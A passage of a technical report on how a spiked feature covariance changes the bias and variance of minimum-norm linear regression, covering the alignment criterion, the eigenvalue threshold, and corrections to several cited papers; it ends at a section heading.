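If β points in a uniformly random direction, its alignment with u averages ‖β‖²/d. G then tends to the same point mass as H, and the bias returns to ‖β‖²(1 − 1/γ), even though the spike remains in the data. Two earlier extensions of the theory would miss a spike that carries signal, judging by the assumptions that Hastie and colleagues report. Richards and co-authors (2020) draw β at random with covariance r²Φ(Σ)/d, where Φ is a fixed function, so no single direction of bounded variance gets more than about 1/d of the signal. Wu and Xu (2020) use the limiting joint distribution of the eigenvalues and the rescaled squared coefficients d(vᵢᵀβ)², where vᵢ is the i-th eigenvector. Each direction has weight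 1/d in that distribution, so the limit loses a spike however large its coefficient. Keeping G as a separate distribution preserves the spike's share of the signal.

Two formulas in the preprint of Hastie and colleagues' paper need correcting before use in a numerical check. For Σ = I, the preprint gives c₀ = γ(γ − 1), but solving the defining equation gives c₀ = 1/(γ(γ − 1)). Its bias formula for evenly spread coefficients, ‖β‖²/(c₀γ²), reduces to the known ‖β‖²(1 − 1/γ) only with the second value. The preprint's general variance formula also lacks a factor c₀ that its later formula for latent factors includes. Without that factor, the variance for Σ = I would be σ²γ instead of σ²/(γ − 1).

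The theorem has two versions, both for features of the form Σ^(1/2)z, where z has independent entries and the eigenvalues of Σ stay between fixed positive bounds. The first assumes that every moment of the entries is bounded and that d/n stays away from 1, and it gives error bounds at finite n and d. The second assumes only that the entries are identically distributed with a bounded moment of some order above four and that H and G converge, and it gives the limit without a rate.

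### A second proof, by updating the pseudoinverse

Li and Sonthalia cover growing spikes in the 2025 paper, which appeared at ICLR 2026. Their formula for a correctly specified linear target, translated into the present notation, gives a limiting excess risk for γ above 1 of

(1 − 1/γ)[‖β‖² + a(ℓγ² − 2ℓγ − ℓ²)/(γ + ℓ)²] + σ²/(γ − 1).

This agrees with the formula derived above, because γ²(1 + ℓ) − (γ + ℓ)² expands to ℓγ² − 2ℓγ − ℓ². In the example, the coefficient of a is 576/324 ≈ 1.78, and 0.9 · 2.78 is again 2.5.

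The proof takes a different route and never introduces κ. It starts by separating the spike from the bulk in the data,

X = A + √ℓ · g uᵀ,

where A is the n × d matrix of bulk features and g holds one standard normal variable per sample. The second term has rank one. Li and Sonthalia use a formula from Carl Meyer's *Generalized Inversion of Modified Matrices* (1973), which expresses the pseudoinverse of such a sum through A⁺ and a few vectors and scalars. Three of these quantities are enough to find the learned fraction:

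- s, the part of u that lies in the null space of A;
- h = A⁺g, the shortest coefficient vector with which the bulk features alone reproduce g on the training data;
- ξ = 1 + √ℓ·uᵀh.

The unlearned fraction along the spike is then, exactly and for any sample,

1 − L = ‖s‖² / (ξ² + ℓ‖s‖²‖h‖²).

When h is short, the bulk features can reproduce the spike with little added norm. The minimum-norm rule then assigns more of the spike's signal to them, and the unlearned fraction grows.

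Random matrix theory gives the limit of each piece. The row space of A is oriented uniformly at random, so ‖s‖² tends to 1 − 1/γ. ‖h‖² equals gᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹g, which tends to 1/(γ − 1). For bounded ℓ, ξ tends to 1 because uᵀh is of order 1/√d. The denominator therefore tends to 1 + ℓ/γ, and 1 − L tends to (γ − 1)/(γ + ℓ), which matches the learned fraction found through κ. In the example, ‖s‖² tends to 0.9 and the denominator to 1.8, so 1 − L tends to one half.

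All of these quantities depend on the bulk matrix A, so they are not independent, and the average of a product need not equal the product of the averages. Much of the proof consists of moment bounds showing that the difference vanishes in the limit.

This derivation also shows why the result still holds for a very strong spike. If ℓ grows in proportion to d, ξ no longer converges to 1, but ℓ‖s‖²‖h‖² grows like d and dominates it. Li and Sonthalia accordingly allow any ℓ from the order of the bulk variance up to order d. Their assumption excludes weaker spikes, but they note that the formula reduces to the one for Σ = I as ℓ goes to zero.

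In exchange, Li and Sonthalia need the distribution of the bulk to be unchanged when we rotate either the samples or the features. Gaussian data satisfy both this condition and the independence condition of Hastie and colleagues. Independent ±1 bulk features are not rotationally invariant, and a randomly rotated matrix with prescribed singular values can be invariant without having independent entries, so neither theorem contains the other. Li and Sonthalia also draw β uniformly from the unit vectors with a given alignment, while Hastie and colleagues fix β.

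### The same limit in a two-layer linear network

The formula also describes a model trained by a nonlinear process. *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae, 2026) studies the network f(x) = cᵀWx, with first-layer weight matrix W and second-layer weight vector c. The network can represent only linear functions of x, but training changes both layers together, so the weights follow a different path from ordinary gradient descent on β. Starting from very small values, the weights first grow along Σβ, the correlation between inputs and labels, and then turn towards β. In the overparameterised case, the network ends close to the minimum-norm solution.

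For Gaussian inputs, noiseless labels and ‖β‖ = 1, their limiting error for γ above 1, with bulk variance 1, is

(1 − 1/γ)[1 − a(1 − (1 + ℓ)/(1 + ℓ/γ)²)].

Multiplying the numerator and denominator of the last fraction by γ² gives the bias formula of this section, and the example again gives 2.5. They derive the formula by starting from ridge regression with a small penalty and letting the penalty go to zero. In that limit κ tends to γ − 1, and its derivative with respect to the penalty tends to γ/(γ − 1), the same factor written above as 1/(1 − 1/γ). They also trained networks with 3,000 inputs and 3,000 hidden units, and over ten trials the errors matched the formula closely. However, the two-phase description of the training dynamics assumes a fixed input dimension and unlimited samples, whereas the test error formula needs more features than samples.

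*Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) derives a limiting risk for the same covariance while studying how best to mix real and synthetic training data. Its β also has unit length and a fixed share along the spike. According to the paper, its results extend to any finite number of spikes.

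## How a spike raises or lowers the bias

In the example with γ = 10 and β = u, a spike of strength 8 raises the bias from 0.9 to 2.5. A spike of strength 80 brings it back to 0.9, and one of strength 1,000 cuts it to about 0.09. To see why, write the limiting bias for γ above 1 as

(1 − 1/γ)(‖β‖² − a) + a·g(ℓ), with g(ℓ) = γ(γ − 1)(1 + ℓ)/(γ + ℓ)².

Each unit of squared coefficient in the bulk adds 1 − 1/γ to the bias, whatever the strength of the spike, and each unit along u adds g(ℓ). With γ and ‖β‖² fixed, the spike affects the bias only through g, and in proportion to a, so it does not affect the bias if β is perpendicular to u. If a quarter of ‖β‖² = 1 lies along a spike of strength 8, the bias is 0.75 · 0.9 + 0.25 · 2.5 = 1.3.

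### Why the bias rises and then falls

The formula is easier to read in terms of the learned fraction along the spike, L = (1 + ℓ)/(γ + ℓ). The unlearned fraction is 1 − L = (γ − 1)/(γ + ℓ), so

g = γL(1 − L).

g is a parabola in L with its maximum, γ/4, at L = 1/2. Without a spike, L = 1/γ and g = 1 − 1/γ. As ℓ grows, L rises steadily towards 1, so g increases while L is below 1/2 and decreases once L is above 1/2.

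When γ is above 2, L starts below 1/2, so g rises with ℓ until it peaks at γ/4, where ℓ = γ − 2. The parabola is symmetric about L = 1/2, so g returns to its no-spike value when L = 1 − 1/γ, at ℓ = γ(γ − 2). It then keeps falling and is close to γ(γ − 1)/ℓ for very strong spikes. When γ is 2 or less, L starts at 1/2 or higher, so a spike can only lower the bias. At γ = 1.5, g is 0.33 without a spike, 0.24 at ℓ = 1 and 0.07 at ℓ = 8.

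A stronger spike gives errors along u more weight in the test error, but also makes those errors smaller. The table shows both effects for γ = 10. The last column is the second column times the fourth, divided by 1 − 1/γ = 0.9 to account for the wrong coefficients that the fit assigns to the bulk.

| ℓ | Variance along u, 1 + ℓ | Learned fraction L | Squared unlearned fraction (1 − L)² | Bias per unit of alignment, g |
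|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.50 |
| 80 | 81 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 1000 | 1001 | 0.991 | 0.00008 | 0.088 |

The variance grows ninefold from ℓ = 0 to ℓ = 8 and again from ℓ = 8 to ℓ = 80, but the squared unlearned fraction shrinks by a factor of only about three over the first range and 25 over the second.

Which effect is larger depends on how the variance 1 + ℓ compares with the implicit ridge κ = γ − 1. A 1% increase in the variance raises the test error from a given coefficient error by 1% and lowers the squared unlearned fraction by about 2L%. When the variance is well below κ, L is so small that doubling it hardly changes the unlearned fraction. When the variance is well above κ, the unlearned fraction is roughly κ/(1 + ℓ), and its square falls faster than the variance rises. The two effects cancel at L = 1/2, where the variance equals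 κ.

A badly sized spike can raise the bias much more when γ is large. At γ = 3 the bias peaks at 0.75, compared with 0.67 without a spike. At γ = 100 it peaks at 25, compared with 0.99.

‖β‖ is fixed in these figures, so the null risk also grows with ℓ. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that a large, well-aligned spike improves prediction, but they measure the error as a share of the null risk.

### When alignment helps

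Now fix the spike and change the direction of β. Turning β towards u while keeping its length moves squared coefficient from the bulk, where each unit costs 1 − 1/γ, to the spike, where it costs g(ℓ). Li and Sonthalia call alignment beneficial when the risk falls as a grows. The limiting variance, σ²/(γ − 1), does not depend on β, so the bias settles the matter. Alignment helps exactly when g(ℓ) is below 1 − 1/γ, and for γ above 1 this gives their criterion:

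ℓ > γ(γ − 2).

An equivalent condition is 1 + ℓ > (γ − 1)², which means that the variance along the spike must exceed the square of the implicit ridge. Li and Sonthalia also simulated spikes with ℓ = γ, for which the criterion gives a switch at γ = 3. In their plots, alignment lowers the error at small γ and raises it at larger γ, as the formula predicts.

The same threshold determines whether adding a spike to features that had none lowers the bias, because that comparison is also between g(ℓ) and its no-spike value. Making an existing spike slightly stronger, however, lowers the bias as soon as ℓ exceeds γ − 2. At γ = 10 and ℓ = 40, for example, a stronger spike would reduce g, but g is 1.48, still well above the 0.9 for a bulk coefficient.

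Even spikes that look large can fail the criterion. Take the thousand equicorrelated features from the first section, with pairwise correlation 0.1 and a spike of strength 111 along the all-ones direction u. If the label depends on the sum of the features, β is parallel to u, and the criterion holds only when γ is below about 11.6, which means at least 87 samples. With 50 samples, each unit of squared coefficient along u adds about 2.5 to the bias, compared with 0.95 for a unit in the bulk. With 200 samples, it adds 0.17, compared with 0.8.

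### When the spike shows in the sample eigenvalues

Analysts usually look for a spike by checking whether one eigenvalue of the sample covariance Σ̂ stands apart from the rest. Whether one does depends on a threshold in ℓ, the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition, first named for a 2005 analysis of complex Gaussian data. Li and Sonthalia show that a spike need not start to help when it becomes visible in this way, but they put the transition in the wrong place.

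They place the threshold at ℓ = (1 + √γ)² because the spike part of the data matrix, √ℓ·guᵀ, then has the same largest singular value as the bulk part A. The two values do match there, since their squares are close to ℓn and (1 + √γ)²n. However, an eigenvalue of Σ̂ separates from the bulk at a much smaller ℓ.

The threshold for the spike strength ℓ is √γ. Baik and Silverstein (2005), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, prove this for data with independent entries that need not be Gaussian. At or below the threshold, the largest sample eigenvalue tends to the upper edge of the bulk, (1 + √γ)². This edge is the value of the top sample eigenvalue at the transition, not the spike strength at which the transition happens. For γ = 10, the threshold is 3.16 and the bulk ends at 17.3. At ℓ = 17.3, the top sample eigenvalue is already near 28.9, far outside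 the bulk.

Baik and Silverstein's simulations are a direct test, because they include spikes that lie between the two candidate thresholds. With 1,000 samples and 2,000 features, they used one direction of variance 3 and another of variance 4, which means ℓ = 2 and ℓ = 3. Both strengths exceed √2 ≈ 1.41, and both are below (1 + √2)² ≈ 5.83. The theory predicts sample eigenvalues of 6 and 6.67. Gaussian data gave 5.85 and 6.40, and data built from ±1 entries gave 6.01 and 6.73. The eigenvalue for ℓ = 2 is too close to the bulk edge at 5.83 to prove much, but the one for ℓ = 3 is clearly outside it. (The paper prints that edge as 3.41, which is a slip.)

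Part of the confusion in this literature comes from different conventions. Statisticians often state the threshold for the population eigenvalue 1 + ℓ, as *Sparse PCA* (2024) does with 1 + √γ, which is the same condition as ℓ > √γ. Li and Sonthalia's 2024 paper quotes Baik and Silverstein's theorem but uses ℓ for both the spike strength and the eigenvalue, so its threshold, read literally, is too high by one. *A Random Matrix Theory of Masked Self-Supervised Regression* (Wortsman, Gerace and colleagues, 2026) writes the covariance as this report does and gives the threshold directly as √(d/n). It studies a model that predicts each feature from all the others, and proves that the spectrum of the model's coefficient matrix changes at the same spike strength.

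### Where the threshold comes from

The threshold follows from the Sherman–Morrison argument that produced κ. The matrix XXᵀ/n has the same nonzero eigenvalues as Σ̂. Split it into the contribution S of the bulk features and the contribution of the feature along u, whose n values are √(1 + ℓ)·z with z standard normal:

XXᵀ/n = S + (1 + ℓ)zzᵀ/n.

A number s above every eigenvalue of S is an eigenvalue of the sum exactly when (1 + ℓ)·zᵀ(sI − S)⁻¹z/n = 1. For large n, the factor that multiplies 1 + ℓ settles near h(s), the average of 1/(s − x) over the eigenvalues x of S. Removing one bulk feature at a time, as before, gives

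s = 1/h + γ/(1 − h).

Substituting h = 1/(1 + ℓ) turns this into the limit from the first section, s = (1 + ℓ)(1 + γ/ℓ). Above the bulk, h falls from 1/(1 + √γ) at the upper edge to zero as s goes to infinity. The equation therefore has a solution outside the bulk only if 1/(1 + ℓ) < 1/(1 + √γ), which means ℓ > √γ.

Matching the norms overstates the threshold because a spike does not have to outweigh the whole bulk. At γ = 10, the ten bulk features per sample give every direction in sample space a variance of around 10, and random variation spreads the eigenvalues from 4.7 to 17.3. A spike adds to that level in one direction, so it only has to be large enough to stand out from the spread. A spike of strength 4 does this, giving a top eigenvalue of 17.5. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, prove a general version for a low-rank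 matrix added to a large random one. The critical strength there also depends on an integral over all the singular values of the noise, not only the largest.

### Visible spikes that hurt, and hidden ones that help

With the correct threshold, the curves ℓ = √γ and ℓ = γ(γ − 2) cross at γ ≈ 2.62. Setting t = √γ reduces γ(γ − 2) = √γ to (t + 1)(t² − t − 1) = 0, so t is the golden ratio. With Li and Sonthalia's threshold, the crossing is at γ ≈ 4.21.

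| γ | An eigenvalue separates above ℓ = √γ | Alignment helps above ℓ = γ(γ − 2) | The matrix norms match at ℓ = (1 + √γ)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.22 | any ℓ > 0 | 4.95 |
| 2.5 | 1.58 | 1.25 | 6.66 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 80 | 17.3 |

Both of their qualitative conclusions still hold after the correction, but over different ranges. For γ below 2.62, some spikes help an aligned target without producing a separate eigenvalue. The gain can be substantial when γ is small, but it is negligible close to the crossing. At γ = 1.5, a spike exactly at the threshold lowers g from 0.33 to 0.22. At γ = 2.5, the strongest spike that produces no separate eigenvalue lowers g from 0.60 to 0.58.

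For γ above 2.62, there is a range of spike strengths where the spike is visible but alignment is harmful. This range is wider than Li and Sonthalia's threshold implies. At γ = 10 it runs from 3.16 to 80, rather than from 17.3 to 80. At γ = 4 it runs from 2 to 8, but their threshold implies no such range. Instead, it implies that for strengths between 8 and 9 alignment helps while the spike is still hidden. A spike of strength 8.5 is visible, since it gives a sample eigenvalue near 14, above the bulk edge of 9.

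### Why the bias passes smoothly through the threshold

The eigenvector that belongs to the top sample eigenvalue also changes its behaviour at √γ. As the first section noted, its squared cosine with u has the limit

(1 − γ/ℓ²)/(1 + γ/ℓ) for ℓ > √γ, and zero otherwise.

We can recover this formula from the eigenvalue limit. Raising the variance along u by a small fraction δ raises a sample eigenvalue s by δ·s times the squared cosine between its eigenvector and u. The squared cosine is therefore the derivative of log s with respect to log(1 + ℓ), and differentiating the log of the eigenvalue limit, (1 + ℓ)(1 + γ/ℓ), gives the expression above.

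Regression on the top sample components alone would have the same threshold, but minimum-norm least squares uses all n components. Its learned fraction, L = uᵀX⁺Xu, is the sum of the squared cosines between u and every sample eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue. Above the threshold, the eigenvectors other than the top one together contribute exactly 1/ℓ to L in the limit. Below it, they contribute all of L, spread across so many eigenvectors that none has a noticeable overlap with u.

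For γ = 10 the shares are as follows.

| ℓ | Top eigenvector | All other eigenvectors | Learned fraction L | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.88 |
| 3.16 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 2.16 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 2.30 |
| 8 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 2.10 |

At the transition, ℓ = √γ, the top eigenvector's share starts to rise from zero, and the combined share of the others stops rising and starts to fall. Each share has a kink there, but the kinks cancel in the sum. L and g are smooth functions of ℓ throughout, with L = 1/√γ and g = √γ − 1 at the transition. The bias peaks at ℓ = γ − 2, which comes before the transition for γ between 2 and 4 and after it for γ above 4. The two points coincide at γ = 4 only because γ − 2 and √γ both equal 2 there.

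The smoothness also follows directly from h. The top eigenvalue depends on h(s) at values of s above the bulk. Interpolation inverts XXᵀ, so the bias depends on h at s = 0, which lies (√γ − 1)² below the bulk when γ > 1. There h equals −1/κ, and the equation for s again gives κ = γ − 1. An eigenvalue that leaves the bulk at the top does not affect this value.

A hidden spike can therefore still improve the fit. According to *Sparse PCA*, when the spike direction u is uniformly random and the spike is below the threshold, no method can estimate u from the features, or even reliably detect that a spike exists. At γ = 10, minimum-norm least squares still recovers almost 32% of a coefficient along a spike just below the threshold, compared with 10% without a spike. It does this without an estimate of u, because the extra variance tilts the whole row space slightly towards u and the labels determine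 the fit within that space.

Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, draw an analogy between the transition and a different effect in the same data model. They take one gradient step in a deep linear network and then run ridge regression on the learned features. Without a penalty, the step leaves the predictor unchanged, so the bias formula still applies. With a penalty, and ‖β‖ = 1, they prove that the learned features can beat every ridge fit on the original features if a/σ² lies between

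(γ + ℓ)²/[ℓ(1 + ℓ)(γ − 1)²] and (γ + ℓ)³/[ℓ(1 + ℓ)(γ − 1)³].

These bounds also vary smoothly with ℓ, and neither changes form at ℓ = √γ. For γ = 10 and ℓ = 1, where no eigenvalue separates from the bulk, they are about 0.75 and 0.91.

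## What spikes do to the variance

A badly sized spike can more than double the bias, but in the proportional limit it leaves the variance at σ²/(γ − 1). Setting β = 0 in the general risk formula removes the bias and gives the variance for any covariance:

variance = σ²S/(1 − S), with S = ΣᵢLᵢ²/n.

A spike can change the variance only through S. One spike moves S by at most about 1/n, so S still tends to 1/γ.

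The fluctuation Lᵢ²E/(nλᵢ) from the derivation, where E is the total test error, is multiplied by λᵢ on new data. The factor λᵢ cancels, so the spike contributes Lᵢ²E/n to the variance. However strong the spike is, this is at most E/n, the variance from estimating one coefficient by ordinary regression.

We can also find the exact size of the effect to order 1/n. The spike uses L of the n units of learning, and the other d − 1 directions share the remaining n − L equally, so

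S = [L² + (n − L)²/(d − 1)]/n.

Without a spike, L would be 1/γ. The spike therefore raises S by (L − 1/γ)²/n, and substituting L = (1 + ℓ)/(γ + ℓ) shows that the variance rises by

(σ²/n)·(ℓ/(γ + ℓ))².

The variance that a spike adds increases with ℓ but never exceeds σ²/n. For γ = 10, ℓ = 8 and 100 samples, it is 0.002σ², on top of a limiting variance of 0.111σ². Any fixed number m of spikes adds at most about mσ²/n, which vanishes as n grows. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* also finds the same limiting variance with a spike as without one.

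Mahdaviyeh and Naulet study a fixed number m of growing spikes as d/n goes to infinity. They bound the variance by about σ²m/n plus a term of order σ²n/d, which agrees with the calculation above. Their bound also contains a term that grows with the largest eigenvalue, so for fixed σ² they need that eigenvalue to grow more slowly than d√n. Each spike adds at most σ²/n to the variance, which suggests that this restriction comes from the method of proof.

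### When one spike matters at finite size

The correction is at most (γ − 1)/n times the limiting variance, so it is negligible when n is much larger than γ. A data set with few samples and very many features can be far from meeting that condition.

Li and Sonthalia (2024) derive a correction of this order, which they write as order 1/d, and check it in two simulations. The first uses d = 5,000 features, between 50 and 200 samples, σ² = 25 and a spike equal in size to the whole bulk combined, so ℓ = d. At n = 50 the limiting variance is 0.25 and the correction adds 0.48, so a single direction out of 5,000 nearly triples the variance. At n = 200 the limiting variance is 1.04 and the correction adds 0.12. Their plots show this effect, which the limiting variance leaves out.

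In the second simulation they set d = 500 and scaled up both the bulk and the spike by a large factor. The simulated risk then matched the limit with or without the correction because γ was small. With 500 features and 200 samples, the correction is about 0.7% of the limiting variance. They attribute the match to the strong bulk, because their printed correction shrinks as the bulk variance grows. But multiplying every feature by the same number leaves the minimum-norm predictions unchanged, so the scaling cannot explain the match. The printed formula omits a factor of the bulk variance that their theorem implies. With the factor restored, the formula gives (σ²/n)·(ℓ/(γ + ℓ))² at any scale, the same expression as above.

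### Many strong spikes

The variance changes in the limit only if the number of spikes grows with the sample size n. Suppose K of the d features are spikes, all very strong, with K/n tending to k < 1. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (Zhou, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) discusses a covariance of this kind, taken from earlier work. It has a few features of variance 1 and a large number J of "junk" features of variance 1/J. Rescaling the junk features to variance 1 gives the other features a variance of J, so they become stronger as J grows.

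For very strong spikes the learned fraction tends to 1. The K spikes use K of the n units of learning, and the d − K bulk directions share the other n − K. Each bulk direction gets

L = (n − K)/(d − K), which tends to (1 − k)/(γ − k),

and the implicit ridge rises from γ − 1 to (γ − 1)/(1 − k). Adding up the squares gives S = k + (1 − k)²/(γ − k), so 1 − S = (1 − k)(γ − 1)/(γ − k). Substituting into σ²S/(1 − S) and simplifying,

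variance → σ²[k/(1 − k) + 1/(γ − 1)].

The term k/(1 − k) is the variance of ordinary least squares with K features and n samples, and 1/(γ − 1) is the variance without spikes. For k = 0.2 and γ = 10, the two terms are 0.25 and 0.111, so the total variance is 0.361σ², more than three times the variance without spikes.

We can reach the same total in two steps. Using a very strong spike adds almost nothing to the norm, so the minimum-norm fit uses the spikes as ordinary regression would. It needs the bulk only for the n − K directions in sample space that the spikes do not span, which it fits with d − K features of equal variance. This adds a variance of σ²(1 − k)/(γ − 1), or 0.089σ² in the example. The errors in the bulk coefficients then act as extra label noise in the regression on the spikes, whose variance is 0.25 · 1.089σ² = 0.272σ². The sum is again 0.361σ². For Gaussian features and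 infinitely strong spikes, the argument holds at any size, and with 100 samples, 20 spikes and 1,000 features it gives an exact average variance of 0.365σ².

Spikes of moderate strength add less variance. The table gives the limiting variance for k = 0.2, γ = 10 and spikes of equal strength, computed by solving the equation for κ numerically.

| Spike strength ℓ | Learned fraction along each spike | Variance divided by σ² |
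|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.111 |
| 8 | 0.48 | 0.148 |
| 80 | 0.88 | 0.290 |
| 1000 | 0.99 | 0.354 |
| infinite | 1 | 0.361 |

The variance always increases with the spike strength ℓ, unlike the bias, which rises and then falls. The variance grows with the sum of the squares of the learned fractions. These fractions always add up to n, so the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, and a stronger spike makes them less equal. This agrees with Holzmüller's lower bound of σ²/(γ − 1) on the variance.

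With K very strong spikes, d features and n samples, the variance is σ²[K/(n − K) + n/(d − n)]. It diverges at n = d, the usual peak, and also at n = K, where the spiked directions alone are just enough to fit the labels. If the spikes have finite strength, the divergence at n = K becomes a finite peak. Between n = K and n = d, the variance is lowest at n = √(Kd), where the two terms are equal. With 20 spikes and 1,000 features, the minimum is 0.33σ², at about 141 samples. The variance is 4.03σ² with 25 samples and 1.04σ² with 500.

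### The effective-rank bound

These formulas need a flat bulk. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, bound the variance for a general covariance, using two measures of how many directions the tail of the spectrum effectively has. Put the eigenvalues in decreasing order and define, for the tail after the first K,

r_K = Σ_{i>K} λᵢ / λ_{K+1} and R_K = (Σ_{i>K} λᵢ)² / Σ_{i>K} λᵢ².

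If the tail eigenvalues are all equal, both numbers are simply the count of tail directions. If a few of them dominate, both are smaller. Bartlett and colleagues split the spectrum at the smallest K for which r_K is at least bn, where b > 1 is a constant. If that K is below a fixed fraction of n, the variance is within constant factors of

σ²(K/n + n/R_K).

The K/n term comes from the top K directions and the n/R_K term from the tail. In the proof, Bartlett and colleagues remove one direction at a time with the Sherman–Morrison formula. For each top direction, the eigenvalue cancels, leaving a contribution of at most a constant over n, as with the single spike. In the tail, the estimator spreads the noise over many low-variance directions, and each receives less of it when R_K is larger.

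With K strong spikes and a flat bulk, R_K is d − K, and the bound becomes σ²[k + 1/(γ − k)]. In the example that is 0.302σ², compared with the true 0.361σ². The two expressions agree when k is small and γ is large, and they differ more as k approaches 1, where ordinary regression on the spikes breaks down. The theorem then no longer gives an upper bound and guarantees only that the expected excess risk is at least a constant times σ². Under the rule for choosing K, a spike belongs to the top group only if its variance exceeds roughly γ/b, and weaker spikes count as part of the tail.

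Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign Overfitting in Ridge Regression*, prove the same upper bound without assuming that the coordinates of the inputs are independent. They require instead that the tail's part of XXᵀ has eigenvalues of comparable size. They call the two groups the "spiked part" and the "tail", and show that their upper and lower bounds match up to constants, though the lower bound on the variance does need independent coordinates. They also write the bound, up to constants, as

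(σ²/n)·Σᵢ λᵢ²/(λᵢ² + t²), where t = Σ_{i>K} λᵢ/n.

This is close to σ²S, with t in the place of the implicit ridge. In the example t is 9.8 and κ is 11.25.

Neither result specifies the constants, so neither can put a number on the variance of a particular problem. Zhou and colleagues give a bound that can. Starting from the implicit-ridge equations, which they treat as exact, they show that 1/(1 − S) is at most

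(1 − K/n)⁻² (1 − n/R_K)⁻¹

for any K below n with R_K above n. In the example this is 1.74, so the variance is at most 0.74σ², about twice the true value. The user may choose K freely. If the 0.2n spikes have strength 8, treating them all as part of the tail gives a better bound, 0.24σ², against a true value of 0.148σ².

### Correlated errors and dependent samples

Lee and Lee's trace theorem for correlated label errors holds for any feature covariance, so it covers any number of spikes. Its proof uses the rotation condition, under which every eigenvector of the error covariance Ω has average squared overlap 1/n with every singular vector of X in sample space. The variance therefore depends on Ω only through its trace.

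They checked this with 500 samples, 1,000 features and a general feature covariance. The errors followed an autoregression, in which each error is ρ times the previous one plus a new shock, so the average error variance is the shock variance divided by 1 − ρ². Combinations of ρ and shock variance with the same average error variance gave the same expected variance, as the theorem predicts.

The theorem requires inputs that are uncorrelated across samples, a condition that time series usually violate. In ordinary regression on one feature, if the feature and the errors both follow an autoregression with ρ = 0.8, then for large n the variance of the coefficient is (1 + ρ²)/(1 − ρ²) ≈ 4.6 times what the trace alone would give.

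Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *Asymptotics of Linear Regression with Linearly Dependent Data*, model dependent inputs as X = AZB, where Z has independent entries, B mixes the features and A mixes the samples. Their errors are independent. For the minimum-norm estimator with γ above 1 and an invertible A, the effect of A follows from the identity

(AZB)⁺ = (ZB)⁺A⁻¹.

A leaves the row space of X unchanged, so it does not affect the bias. The noise enters as A⁻¹ε, so the problem is equivalent to one with independent samples and correlated errors. For Gaussian Z, by the trace theorem, dependence between samples multiplies the expected variance by Tr((AᵀA)⁻¹)/n, regardless of the spikes.

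In one of their examples, every odd-numbered input is a fresh draw, and every even-numbered input is w times a fresh draw plus (1 − w) times the previous input. At w = 1 the inputs are independent, and at w = 0 each one appears twice. The factor rises from 1.3 at w = 0.8 to 21 at w = 0.2, because an interpolator needs large coefficients to fit two nearly identical inputs whose labels have different noise.

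Moniri and Hassani report a different effect because their plots use a small ridge penalty. With w = 0.2, the bias starts to rise near γ = 0.5 instead of γ = 1, and the peak in the error also moves. They attribute this to a smaller effective sample size. The penalty keeps the fit from separating near-duplicates, so each pair acts almost like one sample. Without a penalty, the peak stays at γ = 1 for any w > 0. They also measure the coefficient error, ‖β̂ − β‖², rather than the prediction error, so their curves omit the extra weight that a spike gives to errors along u.

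## Other ways to divide the same error

In the running example (γ = 10, ℓ = 8, β = u and σ² = 1), the excess risk is 2.611. So far we have held the training inputs fixed and averaged only over the label noise, which gives a bias of 2.5 and a variance of 0.111. Many papers also average over the inputs, which gives a bias of 2.25. Li and Sonthalia's 2025 paper divides the error into four parts, and the part they call bias is 2.0. The total is the same under all three definitions, but whether a claim about "the variance" is true can depend on which one is used.

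### Averaging over the inputs as well

Suppose we draw many training sets, each with new inputs and new label noise, and compute β̂ for each. In the textbook definition, the bias measures how far the average of these estimates is from β, and the variance measures how widely they scatter around that average. The average of β̂ᵢ is Lᵢβᵢ, by the definition of the learned fraction, so

bias = Σᵢ(1 − Lᵢ)²λᵢβᵢ².

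In the example this is 0.25 · 9 = 2.25. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, warn that the two terms of the usual risk formula, one for the signal and one for the noise, are not the bias and variance in this sense. With S = ΣᵢLᵢ²/n, a quantity they call γ, their variance is

S/(1 − S) · (bias + σ²).

Here S is 1/10, so the variance is 3.25/9 = 0.361. Label noise accounts for 0.111 of it, as before. The other 0.25 comes from the random draw of the inputs and remains when the labels have no noise.

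This input part is always S times the fixed-input bias, because the fixed-input bias equals the averaged bias divided by 1 − S. With one spike, S tends to 1/γ, so scatter between training sets makes up two thirds of the fixed-input bias at γ = 1.5 and 1% at γ = 100.

When β = u, we can also see the input part geometrically. Without label noise, β̂ is the projection of u onto the row space. Its squared length is L and its component along u is also L, so the part perpendicular to u has squared length L − L², which is 0.25 here. This perpendicular part consists of the wrong coefficients the fit assigns to bulk features. Its direction changes with the training set and it averages to zero, so it belongs to the variance once we average over the inputs.

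The criterion for when alignment helps is the same under both definitions, because averaging over the inputs multiplies what a squared coefficient adds to the bias by the same factor, 1 − 1/γ, in the bulk and along the spike.

How the error is divided does matter for someone who plans to combine several fits. If we average the estimates from B independent training sets, the bias stays the same and the variance falls by a factor of B, as Atanasov and colleagues note. In the example, averaging over two training sets gives an excess risk of 2.43, while pooling them into one regression lowers γ to 5 and the risk to 1.32. With ten training sets, averaging is better. It gives 2.29, while pooling brings γ to 1, where the error diverges. Splitting a single data set in half and averaging the two fits raises the risk here to 4.28, because each half has γ = 20.

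The fixed-input split is better for an analyst who already has the inputs and wants to know how much cleaner labels would reduce the error. In the example, perfect labels would reduce the error of 2.611 by 0.111.

### Variance that needs two sources

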